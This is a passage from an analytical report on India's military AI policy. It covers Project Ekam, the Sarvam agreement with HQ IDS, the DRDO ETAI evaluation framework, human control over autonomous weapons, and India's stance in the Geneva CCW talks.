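This applies less to open-source models, since nobody can withdraw a copy that already runs on an Indian military server. An Indian model does not remove every dependence either, because the critical chips still come from Taiwan and China, as retired Air Vice Marshal Prashant Mohan points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*.

Defence minister Rajnath Singh launched Project Ekam on 28 November 2025 at a conference organised by the Army. Ekam offers "AI as a Service", so units use models on a central platform instead of each installing its own. The platform can host both open-source and Indian models, and the project aims to adapt them to military vocabulary, doctrine and data while keeping the data under the forces' control. *Sashakt, Surakshit and Viksit Bharat goal aimed at building a nation* (2025), on Singh's website, places Ekam under ADITI,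 the iDEX offshoot. Singh also launched an AI handbook for commanders at the event, along with Prakshepan, an Army application that predicts landslides, floods and avalanches.

The Rs 300 crore centre that the ministry discussed with start-ups in April 2026 would train models on Indian terrain, climate and military data for surveillance and decision support, according to Business Today, which cited *The Economic Times*. In this account, the military mainly needed to process data on an industrial scale. Kaur (2026), in *India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub as Startups Hold Talks*, described the plan as at an early stage and expected the centre to also serve as a testing ground. By May the ministry was also talking to BharatGen, a publicly funded group of Indian universities that builds language models, according to Priyadarshini (2026), in *India Eyes Homegrown AI for Defence*. No one has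 publicly confirmed that the centre has opened.

### The Sarvam agreement

Sarvam announced a memorandum of understanding with HQ IDS on 27 October 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026), the company will provide technical support and develop applications for operations, training and decision support. The agreement also covers the joint organisations under HQ IDS.

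Chanakya, a separate division of Sarvam, will do the work using models that include Sarvam 105B. NiftyTrader reported that the company launched Chanakya in March 2026 for systems that run on a customer's own premises, cut off from outside networks. Sarvam also has a speech-to-text model that, according to PIB, the government's press office, covers 22 Indian languages, handles speakers who mix languages and accepts telephone-quality audio. This suggests that transcribing intercepted calls is a likely use, although neither party has announced such a project.

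Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists research, knowledge management, training and decision support among the areas of collaboration. In its announcement, Sarvam also named target acquisition and merging data along the "sensor-to-shooter loop", the chain from detecting something to firing at it. Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) reports that work on those two subjects is conditional on "human oversight retained over operational decisions".

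The condition is loose. Choosing to fire is plainly an operational decision, but it is less clear whether listing a building as a possible target, or ranking it first, is one too. If software lists and ranks the targets and an officer has half a minute to approve each one, a human has technically overseen the decision. Mohan proposes a stricter rule requiring structured, two-step human authorisation before any AI-generated target goes forward. The published terms of the Sarvam agreement contain nothing as specific, though individual project contracts could.

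Those contracts will also determine how much the agreement is worth. The announcements describe a framework for several projects, but no price, delivery date or minimum order is public.

### HQ IDS or the DAIPA?

The DAIPA has no role in the published accounts of Ekam, the proposed centre or the Sarvam agreement. Sanjeev Kumar, who heads the agency because he is Secretary for Defence Production, attended the launch of Ekam, but the official text lists him only as Secretary. Ekam's funding scheme, iDEX, also belongs to his department. The agency may therefore have discussed the project even though the published accounts don't mention it.

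The Sarvam agreement is stronger evidence of a shift. The 2019 order made the DAIPA responsible for choosing a preferred technology stack for the whole defence establishment. The agreement gives the three services access to the same foundation models, infrastructure for AI agents and systems for analysing maps and images. This comes close to a common stack, and HQ IDS arranged it. HQ IDS also led the *Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap* of 2025, which Gowri describes as a 15-year plan for military modernisation that includes projects and uses for AI.

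HQ IDS now appears to lead the publicly known part of joint AI work, though "lead" may overstate its role. Business Standard reports that it is "facilitating" the projects, and no published order transfers the DAIPA's duties to it. The change makes some sense, because HQ IDS officers work with the services' operational needs every day, whereas the DAIPA's head also has to oversee the state arms manufacturers. It is unclear whether Sarvam's models will run on Ekam's platform or on a second one.

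### Civilian strategy and computing power

India's civilian AI policy began with little attention to defence. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* in June 2018, the same month that Chandrasekaran's task force reported. The strategy prioritised healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. Military AI developed separately under the Ministry of Defence.

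Sarvam now connects the two policies. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology selected the company to build a national language model under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for computing power and Indian-built models. Construction World's *MeitY Selects Sarvam AI to Build India’s First Sovereign LLM* reported that Sarvam would receive 4,086 H100 GPUs for six months. Joshi puts the country's total at about 38,000 GPUs in early 2026, so this was a large share for one company, and it was much larger than the Army's Bengaluru machine.

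The armed forces will therefore probably use a finished model trained with computing power that a civilian programme paid for. They are not publicly known to use the mission's chips directly, and they would have good reason not to, since secret data should not go onto shared civilian servers. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reports that the mission released two more Indian-built models in November 2026, but no military use of either is publicly known.

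### Do the services still build in isolation?

Gowri wrote in 2025 that all of India's defence and intelligence organisations were building AI "in silos". Joshi made a similar complaint in February 2026, and Mohan and Vikramaditya repeated it later that year. Mohan relies partly on other commentators, so the four accounts are not fully independent. But Vikramaditya is a serving officer, and evidence from the Air Force itself supports the complaint. In Brahmand's *IAF sets up in-house AI Centre of Excellence* (2023), an Air Force officer said the service had built its whole AI system without seeking outside help. He meant it as a boast, and the choice may have been sensible for secret work, but it left the Air Force with a platform that no other service had helped to design.

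Vikramaditya gives the most detailed account of the problem. Each service has its own data links and information systems, which connect only partially even within that service. The services also lack common data standards. If the Navy records a contact as a "fishing vessel" and the Coast Guard records the same boat as a "small craft", with the position in a different format, software may count two boats. A model trained on one service's labels will also make mistakes with another's. India has no systematic programme to label its military data for training, so a model trained on European landscapes may perform badly in the Himalayas or the Thar Desert. The Army's 26 years of records may help, but only after somebody has cleaned and labelled them.

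Sahni said in his briefing that the Army was using AI under a Joint Communication Architecture and had developed an air defence system at the tri-service level. These would link the services if they work as described. The Sarvam agreement goes further on software. It is meant to let doctrine and lessons from one service's projects feed into the next, according to Prokerala's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026).

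Gowri and Joshi's complaint about isolation is weaker now than when they made it, at least for models, but it still holds for data. If all three services use the same language model but each gives it only its own records, Joshi's objection that AI cannot cross-reference what it never receives still applies. Neither Ekam nor the Sarvam agreement has come with a published data standard for all three services.

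Procurement has changed less. Mohan estimates that a purchase usually takes five to seven years, so equipment meant for the Chinese threat of 2024 would arrive around 2030. Gowri reports that even GPUs are out of date by the time they arrive. Vikramaditya cites an American analysis of Chinese military purchasing requests that found timelines as short as three to six months for AI systems. India's procurement rules, revised in April 2024, now recognise projects whose main product is AI output. The Sarvam framework could also save time if the services can start new projects without choosing a supplier each time. The Army avoids much of the problem by developing applications in-house, but only for software that its own officers can write and maintain.

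Rivalry between the services is harder to measure from outside. As a remedy, Mohan proposes a permanent tri-service AI "fusion cell" with common data standards and a shared doctrine on autonomous targeting. HQ IDS would be the natural place for it, but the Army, Navy and Air Force still control their own networks and budgets and would have to agree to give the cell access to their data.

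## What rules does India accept for military AI?

India accepts that international humanitarian law, the existing laws of war, applies to military AI. This law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. But India has no statute on AI in its armed forces and does not currently support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Its domestic rules are mainly DRDO's criteria for trustworthy AI and a joint policy for the three services.

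### The ETAI framework

General Anil Chauhan, as Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir Kamat, the head of DRDO, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework on 17 October 2024. At the launch, Chauhan stressed that AI must withstand attack as well as work as intended. According to DRDO (2024), its Scientific Analysis Group developed the framework. That laboratory specialises in cryptology, which may explain the concern with attacks.

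The framework starts with five broad principles and sets criteria for judging whether a system meets them. Separate guidelines list the measures that developers should take at each stage of their work. DRDO's announcement names the principles without defining them, but they have fairly standard meanings in AI engineering. For a program that finds vehicles in drone footage, an evaluator might ask:

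| Principle | Possible questions |
|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Does it still work in fog, in snow or with a different camera? |
| Safety and security | Can an enemy fool it with painted patterns, or corrupt its training data? |
| Transparency | Can the operator see why it flagged a vehicle and how confident it was? |
| Fairness | Does it wrongly flag one community's vehicles more often than another's? |
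| Privacy | Who can see the footage, and how long does the unit keep it? |

Suma Varughese, who heads DRDO's electronics and cyber laboratories, described ETAI as a risk-based assessment. In such an assessment, the evaluator estimates how much harm a failure could do and requires more evidence for more dangerous systems. A chatbot that answers questions about leave policy would need a light check, while a program that ranks targets would need long trials. DRDO does not appear to have published its risk levels or pass marks, or to have stated whether a failed assessment stops a project.

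Human control is not among the five principles, so a drone that reliably found and attacked the right tanks without human supervision could do well on all of them. The detailed criteria may cover human control. NITI Aayog's principles for civilian AI do include accountability, according to the law firm JSA.

Nothing public makes ETAI compulsory. The announcement contains no instruction to the services to use it, no penalty for ignoring it and no named body to check compliance. Varughese promised that DRDO would play a key role in implementing it, so one DRDO laboratory could assess another's product. An internal evaluator can be rigorous, and secrecy limits what outsiders can do, but the evaluator needs some independence from the people running the project. No completed ETAI assessment is public, nor is any review by the DAIC, which has had a duty since 2019 to review the ethical use of AI.

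Gowri argues that India has institutions for defence AI but no explicit, enforceable rules. In Gowri's account, compliance depends on each organisation's internal practices, and an organisation that ignores the principles faces no statutory penalty.

The official case for the framework is more practical. Kamat said that reliability and robustness were essential to prevent mission failures and unintended consequences. If so, the services have their own reasons to apply ETAI, since commanders want weapons that keep working in bad weather. This argument is persuasive for reliability and security but much less so for fairness and privacy, because failures there mostly harm civilians, who have no say in whether the system enters service.

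Gowri points to foreign models such as the European Union's AI Act and Brazil's independent impact assessments for high-risk systems, while accepting that they do not directly concern military AI. The EU's law exempts military systems, so India is not unusual in lacking a statute. JSA notes that experts have recommended a Defence AI Regulatory Authority. The ministry could act more quickly by making a satisfactory ETAI assessment a condition of every contract for military AI. This would not need a new law, and suppliers would have to comply to be paid.

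Gowri also recommends reassessing systems after deployment, as the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, has proposed. War produces situations that are missing from the test data, so a system that passed in the laboratory may need to be reassessed soon after it enters combat.

### Human control over the use of force

At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal argued that India must institutionalise human control "as law", according to Rediff's *AI in Defence*. He said only humans can exercise judgement and bear responsibility. He wanted the armed forces to define which functions AI may assist with, where it may make recommendations and which decisions must always remain human, and to test AI-enabled systems as they would a weapon.

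The proposed law and list of decisions reserved for humans would be more useful than a general promise of human oversight, because an inspector could check a weapon against the list. So far no such law or list is public.

A month later, Pubby (2026) reported in *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* that a new AI policy for the three services formally embraced lethal autonomous weapon systems. HQ IDS drew up the policy, which lists these weapons, drone swarms, cyber operations and predictive analysis among the key capabilities for future wars. The policy also calls for "meaningful human oversight". Bose's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reviews an HQ IDS policy paper that is probably the same document.

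Whether the policy contradicts Shinghal depends on what "meaningful" requires, since a lethal autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action. Suppose a commander sends out a drone to destroy air defence radars inside a ten-kilometre square during the next half-hour. The drone finds a radar and attacks it without further approval. The commander chose the type of target, the place and the time, and can be held responsible for the result. But nobody chose that particular radar, and nobody could have called off the attack if an ambulance had stopped beside it.

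India could therefore buy such a drone and still say that a human was responsible. According to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report commissioned by the UN's disarmament research institute, India's position is that commanders retain responsibility for lethal decisions. That leaves open how much a commander must know about each target.

Gowri, who wants stricter rules, also expects human involvement to shrink. Gowri describes an adoption process in which people first take part in the system's decisions, then supervise and step in only when necessary, and finally let it run with minimal intervention once they trust it. This process is for military AI in general, not necessarily for firing weapons. If it did apply to firing weapons, it would conflict with Shinghal's idea that humans must always make some decisions.

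### The ministry's pilot study

The Ministry of Defence had already commissioned a pilot study of lethal autonomous weapons, carried out with the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), a think tank that the ministry funds. The study does not appear to be public. The available information about it comes from a seminar that the defence and foreign ministries jointly organised at the institute in January 2025.

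Samir Kumar Sinha, the Ministry of Defence's Director-General for Acquisition, presented the main points of a ministry study on AI-powered weapons, according to The Hindu's *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India’s aspirations and capabilities*. The study described the weapons as potentially transformative and raised questions about control, accountability and ethical use. It also identified a gap between what India wanted and what its defence industry could make. Sinha said manufacturers were at an early stage of putting AI into military platforms and that foreign export controls on AI components made this harder.

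Sinha gave three reasons for India to develop military AI: to keep its strategic autonomy, prepare its forces for future conflicts and have a meaningful say in shaping international rules. The last reason helps explain India's diplomacy. If influence over the rules depends on having the technology, a country that is still behind has a motive to delay the rules.

### Votes, summits and the Geneva talks

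The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The convention has 128 parties and five protocols, and India has joined all five. The parties can add a protocol for a new kind of weapon (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

Informal discussion of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began in 2013, and the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Pradhan (2025). According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), the group's three basic tasks were to identify the characteristics of these weapons, find a working definition and apply humanitarian law to them. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the group in 2017 and 2018. By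 2019 it had agreed on eleven guiding principles. These affirm that humanitarian law applies in full, but they are not legally binding.

India has been much cooler towards texts written outside Geneva:

| Date | Text | India's response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague | Did not endorse |
| 2023 | US-led political declaration on military AI | Did not endorse |
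| December 2023 | General Assembly request for a UN report on autonomous weapons | Voted against |
| September 2024 | Blueprint from the second REAIM summit, in Seoul | Did not endorse |
| December 2024 | General Assembly call for informal consultations in New York | Abstained |
| February 2026 | "Pathways to Action" from the third REAIM summit, in Spain | Apparently did not endorse |

None of these texts would have banned a weapon. The General Assembly resolution of December 2023 mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Only Russia, Belarus and Mali joined India in voting against it. India objected that a second process would duplicate the work in Geneva. A year later it abstained, which was a softer version of the same position.

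The US-led declaration was voluntary too. Grantland and colleagues quote its call for states to make AI systems transparent to, and auditable by, their own defence personnel. ETAI's guidance for Indian developers is similar, so India's reluctance probably had more to do with who wrote the declaration than with its content.

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit signed the final text, and the United States and China did not. There is less evidence on India. DICS's *Military AI Governance*, a study guide for civil service candidates, describes India's approach as "strategic abstention".

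India accepted the eleven Geneva principles, which are also voluntary. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a text it dislikes. India seems willing to accept non-binding rules if it helped write them and could have blocked them.

In March 2026 the Geneva experts were still struggling to agree on even non-binding elements, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Their chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, warned that if the deadlock continued, some countries might negotiate a separate treaty elsewhere. The experts later agreed on a common way of describing the weapons, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS), Key Concerns, IHL Rules*, another exam guide. They did not settle whether to ban any of these weapons or how much human control to require.

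India was more active that June at the UN's first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. According to NDTV, India's representative said that human accountability must remain central, but that discussion of autonomous weapons should stay grounded in "operational realities" and respect national jurisdictions. He offered ETAI as a contribution to international discussion, and India held a side event to present it.

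Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament from the governing party, also cited the framework at the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October. IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) reports that she said India had co-sponsored the June exchanges. ETAI has become useful to Indian diplomats as evidence of responsible behaviour, but it would be better evidence if they could cite a system that had failed an assessment and what the ministry did about it.

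The November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was the best chance so far to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour by the conference's midpoint. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

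Russia objected, and an all-night session failed to change its position. The conference settled for asking countries to negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that may not be legally binding. Talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Published accounts of the final night focus on Russia and do not single out India, which, like every other party, had to let the text pass. The result suits India because it keeps the issue in Geneva, preserves the veto and postpones any decision on binding rules.

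A few days later, India again called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict. Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that India's UN ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, also suggested that the UN use AI and satellite imagery to anticipate crises.

### Is a binding treaty premature?

India's main argument concerns its neighbours. It fears giving up a type of weapon that China could then use against it. At the January 2025 seminar, the senior diplomat Tanmaya Lal pointed to the region's armed conflicts, cross-border terrorism and two nuclear-armed neighbours. One of the two, China, is also a leader in AI and has a veto in the UN Security Council.

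India also argues that nobody yet knows what the technology can do. DICS reports that India considers a binding instrument "premature" because states should first explore defensive uses such as border surveillance and missile defence. During a missile salvo, a rule requiring an officer to approve each interception could lead to deaths.

Verification is also difficult. An inspector can count missiles or measure a warhead, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that does not. An army could also change a drone from one mode to the other with a software update.

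A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have to ban defensive ones. In their joint appeal of October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to NE Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. A treaty of that kind could ban weapons that target people, for example, and only restrict others. A ship's missile defence could stay legal, with limits on where and when the crew may switch it to automatic.

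Waiting also makes a ban harder to achieve, because armies rarely give up weapons they have come to rely on. The CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. India has joined the protocol that bans them, so it has already accepted an early ban on one class of weapon.

Guterres and Spoljaric added that red lines "will benefit all States". India's pilot study supports this claim somewhat, because if Indian industry is well behind its ambitions and China is ahead, a treaty that both countries obeyed would restrain China more than India. Pakistan, India's other rival, has called for a ban since 2013.

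The difficulty is that both countries would have to obey. China has said it favours a ban, but it defines the unacceptable weapons so narrowly, for example as ones that nobody can stop once launched, that a treaty on its terms would prohibit very little. India would therefore have good reason to reject a treaty that China had refused to join or had weakened in this way. It has less reason to oppose negotiations, since it could press for rules that covered Chinese systems and refuse to sign if it failed. Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS* (2026) urges India to work with like-minded countries on a global framework based on consensus. That would give India a more active role, but requiring consensus would also let Russia block the outcome again.

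### The "lethal autonomous" products of 2022

The Department of Defence Production's 2022 catalogue lists two products under "Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems", but neither is a lethal autonomous weapon. The category is therefore not evidence that India was already building such weapons while its diplomats called for more discussion.

One is a purely defensive dispenser from Bharat Dynamics that protects aircraft from guided missiles. When the sensors detect a threat, it releases flares to decoy heat-seeking missiles or chaff to confuse radar, and automatically chooses the type, number and sequence. It has to act quickly because a missile can arrive within seconds.

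The dispenser also records where it met each threat and adapts its response on later flights. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, uses the term "unpredictable weapons systems" for weapons that keep learning in critical functions after deployment. Such learning does little harm in a flare dispenser, but a missile launcher that kept learning would no longer be quite the same weapon the evaluators had tested.

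The other product, from Bharat Forge, is a towing system for artillery and has no part in aiming or firing. It coordinates the gun's movement with the towing vehicle's so that both can get round hairpin bends.

The Army's swarm drones fit the category's title more closely, although the catalogue lists them under robotics. Their software finds small targets from a high altitude, classifies them as friend or foe and suggests to the operator how to neutralise a threat. As described, the system still leaves the decision to the operator. Full autonomy would be a short step, since the drones already find and identify targets.

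The catalogue therefore does not show that India had lethal autonomous weapons in 2022. India has never promised not to build such weapons, so it would have broken no commitment by having them. The HQ IDS policy of 2026 is far stronger evidence that India wants them. If anything, the catalogue supports the diplomats' complaint that states have no settled definition of these weapons, because the department responsible for making India's arms had listed a device for towing a gun under lethal autonomy.
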